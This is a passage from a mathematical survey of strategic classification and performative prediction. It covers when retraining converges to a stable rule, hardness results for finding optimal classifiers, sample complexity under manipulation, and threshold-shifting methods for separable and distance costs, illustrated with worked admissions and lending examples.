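If $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are the same rule, this is the strategic risk, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. An optimal rule minimises $R(\theta,\theta)$, where both arguments change together. A stable rule only has to satisfy

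$$\theta \in \arg\min_{\varphi}\; R(\theta, \varphi)$$

so it is the best rule for the people who have responded to it. Retraining, or "repeated risk minimisation" in the paper, replaces $\theta_t$ with the rule that does best on the people who responded to $\theta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; R(\theta_t, \varphi)$$

An optimal rule is a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the learner chooses it after accounting for how agents would respond to every rule it might publish. A stable rule is a Nash equilibrium, because the agents' presentations are their best response to the rule and the rule is the learner's best response to those presentations. In the admissions example the optimal threshold is also stable, but in general neither property implies the other.

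Qualified applicants can be better off under a poor stable rule. Their average cost of getting in is 0.1 at a threshold of 6 and 0.4 at a threshold of 7. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that, for a broad class of cost functions, every other Nash equilibrium imposes a lower average cost on qualified individuals than the Stackelberg equilibrium does.

### When retraining converges

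Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if people react weakly enough to the rule, relative to how sharply the loss rises away from a single best rule. They express this condition in terms of three constants.

- **Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$.** Changing the rule's parameters by a distance $d$ changes the distribution of records by at most $\varepsilon d$. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that records would have to travel to turn one into the other.
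- **Smoothness, $\beta$.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the rule changes by at most $\beta d$ when either the rule or the record changes by $d$.
- **Strong convexity, $\gamma$.** As a function of the rule, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in every direction.

The theorem is that if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable rule and retraining converges to it. To see why, suppose we retrain from two different rules, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and get $\varphi = G(\theta)$ and $\varphi' = G(\theta')$. Let $g_\theta$ be the gradient of the expected loss on people who have responded to $\theta$, and suppose that the minima $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ both lie inside the permitted set, so that $g_\theta(\varphi) = 0$ and $g_{\theta'}(\varphi') = 0$.

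Since $g_\theta$ is zero at $\varphi$ and the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the gradient must have grown by the time it reaches $\varphi'$:

$$\|g_\theta(\varphi')\| \ge \gamma\, \|\varphi - \varphi'\|$$

But the other population's gradient, $g_{\theta'}$, is zero at $\varphi'$. The two populations differ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$, and smoothness limits how much that can change the gradient:

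$$\|g_\theta(\varphi')\| = \|g_\theta(\varphi') - g_{\theta'}(\varphi')\| \le \beta\varepsilon\, \|\theta - \theta'\|$$

Putting the two together gives

$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, \|\theta - \theta'\|$$

Each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance between any two rules by at least this factor. Such a map is called a contraction, and repeating it from any starting rule converges to the same fixed point, which is the stable rule. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable rule by a factor of at least 1,024.

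The theorem fails if any of its assumptions is dropped. Suppose the loss is $s\varphi$, which is linear in the rule and so has no curvature, rules lie between -1 and 1, and people respond with $s = \varepsilon\theta$. From any positive rule, retraining jumps to -1 and then alternates between 1 and -1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if one of the conditions fails.

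Retraining can still converge without this guarantee. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, which had 18,357 borrowers and a regularised logistic regression, the theorem required $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.02, and only one of the values they tried, 0.01, was low enough. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values and diverged for large ones. A version that takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting fully also converged for small values of $\varepsilon$, although none of them met the stricter condition they had proved for it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) later showed that gradient steps also converge whenever the ratio is below 1, and that they can fail at 1 or above.

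### When a stable rule is a good one

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between a stable rule $p$ and an optimal rule $o$. Call this distance $d$, and let $L$ be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a record. Since $p$ is the best rule for the people who responded to it, strong convexity means that $o$ does worse on them by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$. And since those people differ from the ones who would respond to $o$ by at most $\varepsilon d$, the loss of $o$ differs between the two groups by at most $L\varepsilon d$. The optimal rule has the lowest strategic risk, so

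$$R(p,p) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2 \;\le\; R(p,o) \;\le\; R(o,o) + L\varepsilon d \;\le\; R(p,p) + L\varepsilon d$$

and therefore $d \le 2L\varepsilon/\gamma$. The stable rule is close to optimal if people react weakly, if the loss depends little on what they present, or if the loss is strongly curved.

A ratio below 1 is not enough to make this bound useful. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varphi^2 - s\varphi$, people respond with $s = 0.8\,\theta$, and rules again lie between -1 and 1. The smoothness and strong convexity constants are both 1, so the ratio is 0.8. Retraining multiplies the rule by 0.8 each round and converges to 0. This is the worst rule available, because the strategic risk, $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 - 0.8\,\theta^2 = -0.3\,\theta^2$, is highest at 0.

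A learner that starts at the optimal rule of 1 has a loss of -0.3. On its current records, a rule of 0.8 would have a loss of -0.32, so it switches. People then respond to the new rule, and the loss rises to -0.192. The direct derivative at 1 is 0.2, which favours lowering the rule, but adding the indirect derivative of -0.8 gives a total of -0.6, which favours raising it. The bound allows a distance of up to 1.6 here, in a range only 2 wide, so it does not rule out this outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable rule can be the worst one, and that the gap between it and the best rule can be arbitrarily large.

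### Why yes-or-no agents escape the theorem

Perdomo and colleagues' simulated borrowers shift their features by $\varepsilon$ times the weights, so they satisfy the sensitivity condition by construction. People who care only about acceptance need not satisfy it. In the earlier example with two features, a slight change in the weights made the agent raise the second feature instead of the first. The two sets of features it presents are about 1.4 apart however small the change in weights, so if a whole group of applicants switches this way, no finite $\varepsilon$ is large enough to satisfy the condition.

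With a single score, the jumps can average out. When the college raises its threshold by a small amount $\delta$, a fifth of the population moves up by about $\delta$, and a share of $\delta/10$ gives up and falls back by about 2. The average movement is at most $0.4\,\delta$, so the sensitivity is no more than 0.4. Retraining still stalls at a bad threshold because the college's loss is an error count, which is neither smooth nor strongly convex. Jagadeesan and colleagues show by example that low sensitivity does not even guarantee that a stable classifier exists. They prove that a locally stable one exists if the error rate on presented features has a continuous derivative, but that condition fails when people bunch exactly at the threshold.

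### Just above a ratio of 1

If the ratio reaches 1, retraining may fail, but another method might still find a stable rule. A stable rule exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the sensitivity is finite, and the set of permitted rules is closed and bounded. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable rule is PPAD-complete when the ratio is just above 1. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method of finding it. They include computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game.

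Their construction uses the same loss as the example above, with vectors in place of numbers: $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\varphi\|^2 - \varphi \cdot s$. If people respond with $s = g(\theta)$, retraining turns $\theta$ into $g(\theta)$, so a stable rule is a point that $g$ leaves where it is. Now take any hard fixed-point problem, with map $T$, and let people respond with

$$g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\, T(\theta)$$

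$g$ and $T$ have the same fixed points. If $\lambda$ is small, $g$ barely changes the rule, and the ratio is close to 1. The difference between $\theta$ and $g(\theta)$ is $\lambda$ times the difference between $\theta$ and $T(\theta)$, so a smaller $\lambda$ requires a correspondingly more precise solver.

The ratio above 1 at which the problem becomes hard therefore depends on the accuracy required. For an accuracy of 0.001, finding a stable rule is already hard among problems with ratios up to about 1.07, even if the loss is quadratic and people's response is linear apart from a constant. Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm for ratios closer to 1, so retraining fails at a ratio of exactly 1 because of the method, not because the problem is hard. They also show that any method that learns only by submitting rules and seeing what retraining returns may need a number of attempts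 that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

None of this settles the matter for strategic classification. The proof lets people respond in whatever way makes the problem hard, whereas real applicants respond by minimising a cost. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness for a variant in which the learner also influences the manipulation costs, for example through audits. For the standard model they leave the question open, and suspect that it may be easier. (Finding an optimal rule is a separate problem, with its own hardness results.)

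A learner can also avoid the difficulty by using a random mixture of rules instead of a single one. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the learner draw a rule at random from those it has used so far, and people respond to the rule drawn. They call such a mixture stable if no single rule would have had a lower expected loss on the same records. They prove that the mixture becomes stable if the learner's updates have "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule on the records it has seen. Retraining on all past records, not just the latest batch, has this property if the loss is strongly convex and its gradient is bounded. After $T$ rounds of this retraining, the mixture is within a constant times $(1+\log T)/T$ of being stable.

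The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, so it also covers responses that change abruptly with the rule. Suppose that the loss is $(s-\theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is the rule and $s$ is the response, and that people respond with $s=1$ if $\theta \le 1/2$ and $s=0$ otherwise. Retraining on only the latest response makes the rule alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past responses, starting from $\theta=0$, gives the rules 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach the optimal rule of 1/2.

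But the comparison still holds the records fixed, so a stable mixture can be as bad as a stable rule. In the example with a ratio of 0.8, retraining on all past records also drifts towards 0, but more slowly.

### When the agents look ahead

In all these cases agents respond to the current rule without considering how the learner will react. They have reason to consider it when the learner adapts faster than they do, so Zrnic and colleagues treat the slower side as the leader. A slow learner leaves each rule in place long enough for agents to settle into their best response, so it can choose a rule based on the response it will produce. When the learner is fast, it refits until it has the best rule for whatever agents currently present, and they can choose what to present based on the rule that will result. The fast learner can correctly use the direct derivative alone because agents stay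 put while it retrains.

Both results require that each side have a unique best reply and that the learner know how often agents adapt. For play to approach the learner's equilibrium, agents must do nearly as well as their best response between the learner's updates, and the learner's strategic risk must be convex and not change too steeply. The learner can then try slightly perturbed rules and see how its loss changes. For play to approach the agents' equilibrium, the learner must reach its best reply between the agents' moves. The agents must do as well in the long run as the best fixed action, given how the learner reacts, and their behaviour must change continuously with what they have seen.

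In the earlier example of two firms, the leader earned more. In strategic classification, the learner can prefer to follow, and the agents may prefer this too. Zrnic and colleagues show this for a linear regression in which everyone can shift their features by up to a budget $B$. Suppose there is one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the true slope is 1, there is no noise, and everyone shifts up by $m$. The learner's best slope is then $1/(1+m^2)$, and the shift raises the average prediction by $m/(1+m^2)$.

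With a budget of 2, if the learner leads, people shift by the full 2 for any positive slope, so the learner sets the slope at 0.2. Its loss is 0.4, and people gain 0.4. If the people lead, they know that a larger shift will bring a lower slope, so they choose $m = 1$, which maximises their gain, $m/(1+m^2)$. The learner replies with a slope of 0.5. Its loss falls to 0.25, and people gain 0.5 while moving half as far. With a budget of 1 or less, the order of play makes no difference.

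In their logistic regression model, where only unqualified people move, the advantage of having the agents lead can also disappear. In simulations with a budget of 2, both sides did clearly better when the agents led if 10 or 50 per cent of people were qualified. The two equilibria coincided if 90 per cent were qualified or if the budget was 1.

The linear example depends on the regression having no intercept. With an intercept, the learner could subtract a shift that is the same for everybody and would have no loss, whichever side moved first. The example also treats the population as a single player. When everyone shifts by 1 and the slope is 0.5, any one person would do better to shift by 2, since a single applicant hardly affects the slope. To lead, the agents would have to hold each other to the smaller shift, much as the ride-hailing drivers had to agree to log off together.

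## How hard is it to find the learner's best rule?

A learner that wants the best rule, not just a stable one, has to search for it. The search may take too much computing time, even if the learner knows everything about the population. Separately, the learner may have too few records to tell a good rule from a bad one. The computing problem already arises with three applicants.

Suppose the applicants stand at three points in a row. Moving to a neighbouring point costs 1.5, and moving from one end to the other costs 3. Acceptance is worth 2, so applicants will move one step to be accepted but not two. The applicants on the left and in the middle are qualified, and the one on the right is not.

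If the learner follows the true labels and accepts the left and middle points, the applicant on the right moves to the middle and is wrongly accepted. If it accepts only the left point, the middle applicant moves there but the right applicant can't reach it, so there are no errors. If it accepts only the middle point, the qualified applicant on the left and the unqualified one on the right both move there, which makes one error. Accepting nobody is worse, with two errors.

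So the learner should accept the middle point exactly when it rejects the left one. This means it can't choose the labels one at a time, and with 100 points there are more than $10^{30}$ combinations of labels. Without manipulation, a learner that knew every true label could copy them and wouldn't need to search.

### The best rule overall

Hardt and colleagues prove that no fast method avoids this search in general. Their result applies to a finite population $X$ of equally weighted people, with a complete list of true labels and a manipulation cost that is a metric, meaning that it is the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than a direct move. In this setting, it is NP-hard to come within $1/|X|^{\eta}$ of the best achievable accuracy, for any constant $\eta$ above 0. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions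 are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula has $m$ clauses, each listing three literals, such as "A is true" or "B is false". The question is whether one can pick a literal from every clause without any two picks contradicting each other. Hardt and colleagues turn the formula into a population where every move costs either 1.5, which is worth paying, or 2.5, which is not. They use identical copies of a point to give it more weight, and $K$ below is a large number. The population has four kinds of point:

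- A pair point for each pair of clauses. It is qualified and has weight $2K$, so the learner wants to let it in.
- A link point for each pair of compatible literals from different clauses, with a weight of only 1. A pair point can move to any link point for its two clauses.
- A literal point for each of the $3m$ literals. It is unqualified, has weight $K(m-1-\tfrac1m)$, and can move to any link point that involves it.
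- A single blocker, which is unqualified, weighs as much as all the pair points together, and can move to any of them.

Because of the blocker, the learner gains nothing by accepting a pair point directly. It can only let pair points in by accepting link points, and each link point also lets in its two literal points. But a literal point counts against the learner only once, however many accepted link points involve it, so the learner should let in all the pair points while letting in as few literal points as possible.

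With four clauses, each pair point gains the learner $2K$ and each literal point costs it $2.75K$. If the formula has a solution, four literals serve all six pairs, for a gain of $12K - 11K = K$ over rejecting everyone (minus 6 for the link points themselves). If two of the four picks contradict each other, one pair has no link point and the result is $10K - 11K = -K$. Adding a fifth literal to fix this gives $12K - 13.75K$, which is worse. The learner can therefore beat rejecting everyone only if the formula has a solution. (The printed formula for this gain lacks the minus sign in front of the literal points' cost.)

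The gain is a small share of the population, about 1 in 57 with four clauses and 1 in 49,500 with a hundred. The tolerance in the theorem also shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method that always gets within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy.

### Rules that no single change improves

When the best solution is too hard to find, a common fallback is local search, which starts with some rule, changes one label at a time as long as accuracy improves, and stops when no single change helps. Anagnostides and colleagues, who also proved the PPAD-completeness result for stable rules, state that even such a locally optimal rule is PLS-hard to find. PLS is the class of problems whose goal is to find a solution that no small change can improve, and a PLS-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Each step is easy, but the search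 can take exponentially many steps.

Their reduction starts from local max-cut. Given a graph with weighted edges, the task is to split the vertices into two sides so that moving any one vertex across would not increase the total weight of the edges between the sides. The corresponding population has three kinds of point:

- A vertex point for each vertex. It is unqualified, and its weight is the total weight of the vertex's edges.
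- An edge point for each edge of weight $w$. It is qualified and has weight $2w$.
- A guard for each edge, which is unqualified and has weight $2w+1$.

An edge point is close to its guard and to its two vertex points. With acceptance worth 2, close moves cost 1.6 and all others 2.4. (The paper uses labels 0 and 1, with costs of 0.8 and 1.2.)

Suppose the learner accepts only some of the vertex points. For an edge of weight $w$ with one accepted end, the learner gains $2w$ from the edge point and loses $w$ from the vertex point, a net gain of $w$. If both ends are accepted, it gains $2w$ and loses $2w$. The total gain over rejecting everyone therefore equals the weight of the cut between accepted and rejected vertices. Accepting edge points or guards as well never increases the gain, because it lets in a guard that outweighs the edge point. The best rule overall therefore gives a maximum cut,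 which is a second proof that finding the best rule is NP-hard.

The argument about local optima has a gap, because the rule that accepts everyone is a counterexample to Anagnostides and colleagues' claim that a locally optimal rule never accepts an edge point or a guard. If the learner changes any one label to "reject", the person at that point moves to a nearby point that is still accepted, so everyone is still accepted. For a triangle whose edges all have weight 1, accepting everyone is correct for 29 per cent of the population, while accepting only one vertex point is correct for 81 per cent.

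A locally optimal rule in this sense is easy to find whatever the costs. The learner starts by accepting everyone. Whenever an unqualified person at an accepted point has no other accepted point within reach, the learner rejects that point. Each change corrects an error and affects nobody else, so the process ends after at most $|X|$ changes. After that, accepting a rejected point would let in only unqualified people, and rejecting an accepted point would either make no difference or shut out someone qualified. The theorem therefore can't hold as stated unless every problem in PLS is easy.

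A weaker hardness result still holds if the learner may accept only vertex points. Finding a locally optimal rule is then the same problem as local max-cut, so it is PLS-hard. A local search that starts from such a rule moves only to other rules of this kind, and on some graphs it can take exponentially many steps. Without the restriction, a locally optimal rule is easy to find, but local optimality guarantees little about accuracy, and a search that starts from a sensible rule may still take very long to reach a local optimum.

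### What hardness means for an ordinary dataset

These worst-case results imply that no fast algorithm can handle every population and cost function unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm, but they don't imply that any particular dataset is hard. The hard populations have costs that encode a logical formula or a graph, whereas the cost of raising a test score usually just grows with the size of the increase. A college with a single score can try every threshold, and the difficulty also disappears for the "separable" costs in the next section.

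The results rule out a general-purpose solver that is both fast and guaranteed to be near-optimal. A fast method with a guarantee has to exploit structure in the costs, search a limited set of rules, or target a weaker goal.

### How many records the learner needs

Even with unlimited computing time, a learner that has only a sample of the population may choose a rule that fits the sample by luck. The risk is greater with a more flexible class of rules. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible pattern of acceptances and rejections. Thresholds on one score have a VC dimension of 1, since no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Linear rules on $p$ features have a VC dimension of $p+1$.

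Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-learning for Strategic Classification*, define a strategic VC dimension, or SVC, which counts the patterns of outcomes after agents have responded. Each agent has features $x_i$ and a value $r_i$ for being accepted, which is 2 in the standard model but may vary between agents or even be negative. For $n$ agents, let the rule $f$ range over the class $\mathcal{H}$ and count the distinct patterns

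$$\big(f(\Delta_f(x_1, r_1)),\; \dots,\; f(\Delta_f(x_n, r_n))\big)$$

The SVC is the largest $n$ for which some group of $n$ agents can receive all $2^n$ patterns.

If $d$ is the SVC, the learner needs at most about

$$\frac{C}{\epsilon^2}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

records, where $C$ is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule with the fewest errors on the sample, counted after responses, then has a strategic risk within $\epsilon$ of the best in the class. The proof treats "publish $f$, let the agent respond, record the outcome" as a single rule applied to the agent's true features, so the ordinary theory of learning from samples applies. Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the number of records, as it does without manipulation.

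The bound assumes that the learner's records show agents' true features and that the learner can work out how each agent will respond. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, point out that a learner can collect true features by accepting everyone for a while, since nobody then has a reason to change their features. A bank that did this would make many bad loans.

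In the admissions example, manipulation doesn't increase the amount of data needed. Publishing a threshold $t$ admits everyone who starts above $t-2$, so the outcomes still follow a threshold and the SVC is 1. Sundaram and colleagues prove a similar result for linear rules. If the cost is the same norm for everyone (a measure of length, such as ordinary distance), the SVC is $p+1$, the same as the VC dimension, even when agents value acceptance differently.

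If each agent has their own cost function, however, the SVC of linear rules is infinite even with only two features. Suppose $n$ agents start at the same spot, and a circle around them has $2^n$ points on it, one for every subset of the agents. Each agent's cost function makes it worth moving to exactly those points whose subset includes that agent. A line can cut off any one of these points from the rest of the circle, and then exactly the agents in that point's subset will move across it. Since this works for every $n$, no finite sample is enough to guarantee a near-optimal rule for all populations.

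### When a learnable class stops being learnable

Cohen and colleagues study how much manipulation can increase the amount of data needed in general. They represent the possible moves as a graph in which each agent can reach at most $k$ alternatives. If the VC dimension is $d$ before agents respond, they prove that it is at most $d\log(kd)$ afterwards and can be as high as $d\log k$.

A small case shows where the logarithm comes from. Two agents have four alternatives each, named 00, 01, 10 and 11, and there are four rules with the same names. Rule 10 accepts only the first agent's alternative 10, rule 01 accepts only the second agent's alternative 01, rule 11 accepts both agents' alternative 11, and rule 00 accepts nothing. No two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. Once the agents respond, though, the two digits of each rule's name match the two agents' outcomes, with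 1 meaning accepted, so all four patterns occur. The same construction works for ten agents with 1,024 alternatives each. A thousandfold increase in the number of alternatives therefore requires only about ten times as much data.

If the learner doesn't know the graph but has a list of $N$ candidates that includes the true one, and some rule in the class makes no errors, the requirement grows by a term of order $k\log N$. Data can never rule out a graph for allowing too many moves, so Cohen and colleagues choose the graph with the fewest moves among the candidates that fit the data.

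Their bound is no help when agents can reach infinitely many points, as they can with any continuous feature. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found that manipulation can then raise or lower the VC dimension, and can even make an unlearnable class learnable. They could not find a class whose dimension went from finite to infinite, and suspected that none existed. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) constructs one on the real line, where everyone can move the same fixed distance.

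Their construction encodes sets of numbers in decimals. For each subset $S$ of the numbers 1 to $n$, one rule accepts only the points $i + x_S$ for $i$ in $S$, where $x_S$ has a 1 in the $j$-th decimal place for each $j$ in $S$. For $S = \{1, 3\}$, the rule accepts 1.101 and 3.101. No two rules share an accepted point, so the VC dimension is 1. If agents start at $1\tfrac13$, $2\tfrac13$ and so on, and each can move up to $\tfrac13$, then agent $i$ can reach $i + x_S$ for every $S$. The rule for $S$ therefore accepts agent $i$ exactly when $i$ is in $S$, so all $2^n$ patterns occur. A more elaborate version gives a single class whose dimension after responses is infinite for every moving distance.

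Lenders would not use such rules. Filmus and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if both the rules and the possible moves have formulas with a fixed number of parameters, built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear and polynomial rules, decision trees, common neural networks and most standard cost functions. If the formulas use only polynomials, with $q$ parameters and $p$ features, the dimension after responses is at most of order $q^2 p\log D$, where $D$ measures the length and degree of the formulas.

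*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) notes that there is still no algorithm that can learn under every possible pattern of moves, because if everyone can move anywhere for free, a rule that accepts even one point accepts everybody. A finite SVC also no longer guarantees learnability if changing one's features can change one's true label, according to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025).

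### Linear rules that are quick to find

Learning a linear rule may require only a modest amount of data, yet finding the best one can still take too long. Even without manipulation, finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard if no linear rule is perfect. Sundaram and colleagues therefore consider samples on which some linear rule makes no errors once agents have responded.

Suppose the cost is ordinary distance and $w$ has length 1. An agent who values acceptance at $r_i$ then gets in when $w \cdot x_i + b \ge -r_i$. The learner needs this inequality to hold for every qualified agent and fail for every unqualified one. If everyone values acceptance at 2, the learner can find a boundary that separates qualified from unqualified agents by their true features, then move it 2 units towards the accepted side, just as the college moved its threshold from 5 to 7.

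If the $r_i$ differ, requiring $w$ to have length exactly 1 makes the problem non-convex, because such vectors form the surface of a ball, and the average of two different points on the surface lies inside the ball. Sundaram and colleagues allow $w$ to be shorter, which makes the problem convex and quick to solve. They then show that the learner can stretch the solution back to length 1 as long as no qualified agent values acceptance more than any unqualified agent does.

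Without that condition the problem is NP-hard. The proof encodes the task of dividing a list of $p$ whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Some agents force every coordinate of $w$ to lie between $-1/\sqrt{p}$ and $1/\sqrt{p}$, so $w$ can have length 1 only if each coordinate equals one of those two values. The sign of each coordinate assigns the corresponding number to a group, and the remaining agents force the two sums to be equal.

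Differences in cost cause the same difficulty. An agent who values acceptance at 4 behaves like one who values it at 2 and whose moves each cost half as much. So finding a perfect linear rule is also NP-hard when agents value acceptance equally but have different costs. Sundaram and colleagues give a fast method for costs that differ between agents only in the adversarial case, where unqualified agents want to be accepted and qualified agents want to be rejected. Their hardness results apply to finding the rule with the fewest errors on the sample, and the researchers leave open whether another way of learning could be fast.

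## When can the agents' response be written into the learner's loss?

The learner needs to solve the inner problem only to find the decision each person ends up with. If a formula gives that decision from the published rule and the person's true features, the learner can put the formula into its loss and solve an ordinary single-level problem. Such formulas exist only under fairly strict assumptions about costs, rules or payoffs.

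### When every position has a price

The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school. But if a school counts books when it admits pupils, parents can buy an attic full of them. A family with 50 books that wants to show 100 pays for the other 50. Hardt and colleagues, who give this example, call a cost separable if it has the form

$$c(x,z) = \max\{0,\; c_2(z) - c_1(x)\}$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both the price of a collection of books, and getting rid of books is free.

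Take any rule $f$, however intricate, and let $s$ be the lowest value of $c_2$ among the positions it accepts. The position at $s$ is the cheapest way in for everybody, so a person gets in exactly when

$$c_1(x) > s - 2$$

Nothing else about $f$ affects who gets in, so the learner would accept the same people if it instead accepted every position with $c_2(z) \ge s$. It can therefore consider only thresholds on $c_2$ without doing any worse, so it has to find only one number, $s$.

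Hardt and colleagues' Algorithm 1 finds it from $m$ labelled examples of true features:

- For each example, compute $t_i = c_1(x_i)$. Let $s_i$ be the highest value of $c_2$ between $t_i$ and $t_i + 2$, which is the highest threshold this person would pay to reach. Add one more candidate, $s = \infty$, which rejects everybody.
- For each candidate $s$, count the errors that result from accepting everyone with $c_1(x_j) \ge s - 2$ and rejecting everyone else.
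- Publish the threshold with the fewest errors.

These $m+1$ candidates are enough, because the count changes only when the threshold passes the limit of somebody in the sample.

Suppose a shelf of books costs 0.8 and a school has records of five applicants, whose families own 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 shelves. The applicants with 1, 6 and 8 shelves are qualified. A family will buy up to two shelves, since two cost 1.6 and three cost 2.4.

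| True shelves | Label | $t_i$ | $s_i$ | Threshold in shelves | Who gets in | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 2 |
| 3 | -1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5 | 3, 4, 6, 8 | 3 |
| 4 | -1 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6 | 4, 6, 8 | 2 |
| 6 | +1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8 | 6, 8 | 1 |
| 8 | +1 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| none | | | $\infty$ | none | nobody | 3 |

The algorithm publishes a threshold of 8 shelves. The family with 6 buys two more, and the family with 4 buys none because reaching the threshold would cost 3.2. The algorithm then misclassifies only the qualified child with one shelf. A threshold of 5 would also make one error if no family responded, but it would make three after families bought books.

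No move in this example costs exactly 2, and the proof assumes that none ever does. If families could buy books in any quantity, $s_i$ would equal $t_i + 2$. Family $i$ would then only break even and would not move, but the algorithm would count it as accepted.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the published rule has a strategic accuracy within $\epsilon$ of the best that any rule could achieve, provided that

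$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m+1)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{8m}} \le \frac{\epsilon}{8}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this requires about 395,000 examples, but the constants are larger than necessary. Each outcome depends only on whether one number passes a threshold, so the VC dimension is 1 and a much smaller sample should be enough.

The guarantee holds however complicated the true labels are, even if no fast algorithm could learn to predict them from fixed data, because the algorithm uses the labels only to count the errors of $m+1$ thresholds. But the guarantee compares the rule with the best one available after people respond, which may still be inaccurate. Suppose that only children in homes with an odd number of shelves were qualified. The algorithm would still find a nearly optimal threshold, but that threshold, like any other rule, would be right only about half the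 time.

People often have several ways to move, each with its own separable cost, and choose the cheapest. With $k$ such costs, the learner can restrict itself to rules that set $k$ thresholds and accept only positions that pass all of them. It then accepts a person if at least one of the $k$ ways costs less than 2. The printed version of the algorithm is too strict, because it counts a person as accepted only if all $k$ do. The learner has to try every combination of thresholds, so with $m$ examples the running time grows like $m^k$. For 1,000 examples, there are about a thousand combinations with one cost, a million with two and a billion with three.

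Any cost on a finite population $X$ is the minimum of $k$ separable costs, with $k$ at most $|X|^2$. This doesn't contradict the hardness results in the last section, because the method is slow when $k$ is that large.

Sundaram and colleagues object that separable costs are unrealistic. Under a separable cost, if staying put is free, then for any two positions, moving in at least one direction must also be free. But a student with an average grade of 85 and an SAT score of 1500 would have to work to reach 95 and 1300, and so would a student moving the other way.

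The same problem affects the linear cost that Hardt and colleagues use as an illustration, $\max\{0, \alpha \cdot (z-x)\}$, because a decrease in one feature offsets the cost of an increase in another. Shrivastava and colleagues' per-feature cost looks similar, but it doesn't allow such offsets and isn't separable. For example, if each unit of increase costs 1, moving between $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ costs 3 in either direction.

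### Moving a straight boundary

Distance costs the same in both directions, so it isn't separable either. But if the learner uses linear rules and everyone pays the same distance cost, it can fit a boundary to true features and then shift it, as in the last section, even if no linear rule is perfect. Under plain distance, or half its square, an agent will travel up to 2 units, and each unit in the direction of $w$ adds $\|w\|$ to the score $w \cdot x + b$. So the people who get in are those with

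$$w \cdot x + b + 2\|w\| \ge 0$$

This is the original half-space with its boundary moved back by 2. What happens to anyone who starts exactly 2 from the original boundary depends on the tie-breaking rule.

To compensate, the learner subtracts $2\|w\|$ from the fitted rule's intercept before publishing the rule. If the fitted rule has $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -5$, the learner publishes $b = -7$. An agent at $(5,3)$ scores 0.4 under the fitted rule and -1.6 under the published one, so they move 1.6 units and are accepted. An agent at $(3,2)$ scores -3.6 under the published rule and is rejected, as they would be under the fitted rule. If the same rule were written as $w = (3,4)$ and $b = -25$, the learner would have to subtract 10, because $w$ now has length 5.

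Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that the published rule's strategic risk equals the fitted rule's ordinary risk. The best rule obtained this way is optimal among linear rules, because every published linear rule has the same effect as some linear rule applied to the true features. So if the learner knows the cost, manipulation doesn't reduce the accuracy that linear rules can achieve.

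For other norms, the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ replaces $\|w\|$. It is the most an agent can add to their score per unit of distance in that norm. Shrivastava and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their per-feature costs, where the learner subtracts $2\max_j w_j/\alpha_j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the cost per unit of feature $j$. With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and both costs equal to 1, the learner subtracts 1.6.

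### Where the shift fails

The learner must be free to choose the intercept. Some models, including the one Brückner and Scheffer solved, fix it at zero, so the decision boundary always passes through the origin and the learner can't move it back.

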